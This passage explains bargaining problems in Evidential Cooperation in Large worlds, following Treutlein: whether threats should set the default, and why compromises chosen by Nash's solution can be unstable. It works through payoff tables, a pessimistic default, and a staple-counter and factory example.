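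Treutlein doubts that threats should set the default. People often can't credibly commit to carrying out a threat, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. If they do refuse, they shouldn't measure their gains from a deal against what a threatener has committed to do. He expects threats to matter even less in ECL than in ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the question open. Attempts to design bargaining rules that resist threats have only partly succeeded. Under one such rule, a player gains nothing from a button that simply destroys some of another player's utility, but can still gain from damage that happens only if the other doesn't give in, such as stopping a factory unless someone pays.

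### Compromises that some would leave

Ordinary conduct seems a better default than threats, but with more than two agents it can lead to an unstable compromise. A compromise is unstable if some group of players could all do better by leaving it and cooperating only with each other. In one of Treutlein's examples, three players get 3 each if they all pursue their own aims, and the first two could get 5 each by cooperating. Nash's solution for all three gives the first two about 4.33 each, so they would do better to leave. It gives the third about 5.67, because that player is easy to help but can do little for the others. A compromise with payoffs of 5, 5 and 3 would be stable, but Nash's solution doesn't select it.

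In another example, no stable compromise is at least as good for everyone as the default.

| | First player | Second player | Third player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Each pursues its own aim** | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| **The first two pursue an aim they share** | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| **The first two also serve the third** | 6 | 6 | 17 |

The third player benefits by accident when the first two pursue their separate aims, as the staple counter does from the factory. Everyone prefers the last row to the first, but the first two players can get 8 each by ignoring the third. A compromise would have to give them at least 8 each to keep them from leaving, and give the third player 15 to match the default. No combination of actions achieves both. Treutlein considers this a strong argument against using the Nash equilibrium as the disagreement point. The third player can lose 10 units even though no one has threatened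 it.

He proposes a more pessimistic default. Each player assumes that the others will form whatever groups they like, and that each group will do something efficient for its own members. The player's default is the best outcome it can guarantee itself under that assumption. This excludes harm done merely to improve a bargaining position, but it also means that players can't count on accidental benefits. In the last example, the third player's default falls from 15 to 5. The staple counter's default would be 10 if some other civilisation could persuade the owners to use the by-product's steel for something else.

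Treutlein proves that when utilities are separable, some stable compromise is always at least as good for everyone as this default. But the compromise chosen by Nash's solution need not be stable. In the example where the third player could do little for the others, the pessimistic default is again 3 each, so Nash's solution is unchanged and the first two players would still leave. The first open problem Treutlein lists is how to model what agents would do without ECL.

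### Choosing a default

An agent that only has to decide whether to pay does not need a default. It needs to know how likely the factory is to stop if it adopts a policy of paying, and how likely if it adopts a policy of refusing. Those probabilities depend on whether stopping serves any purpose of the owners, whether they predict the agent accurately, and whether they would have adopted their policy if they had expected a refusal from the start. An agent that knew these things could choose its policy without deciding whether to call the proposal extortion.

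Dividing the gains from a deal is harder, because both parties have to start from the same default. If the agent treats 15 staples as the default, it will offer nothing. If the owners treat 10 as the default, they will expect a payment worth 2 and stop the factory when they predict that it won't come. The agent then ends up with 10 staples and the owners lose 1, so both do worse than if they had agreed on either default. To agree, they would need an argument for one default that each could expect the other to find convincing, even though they gain from different ones. They couldn't settle which default is right by learning more about either room.

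For two agents, the best candidate for the no-deal outcome seems to be what each would do if it ignored how the other might respond. Neither can then improve its position by making a threat, although it might still try to do so by changing its own aims beforehand. This default is much less secure when others can make deals too, because an agent may be relying on benefits that nobody meant to provide.
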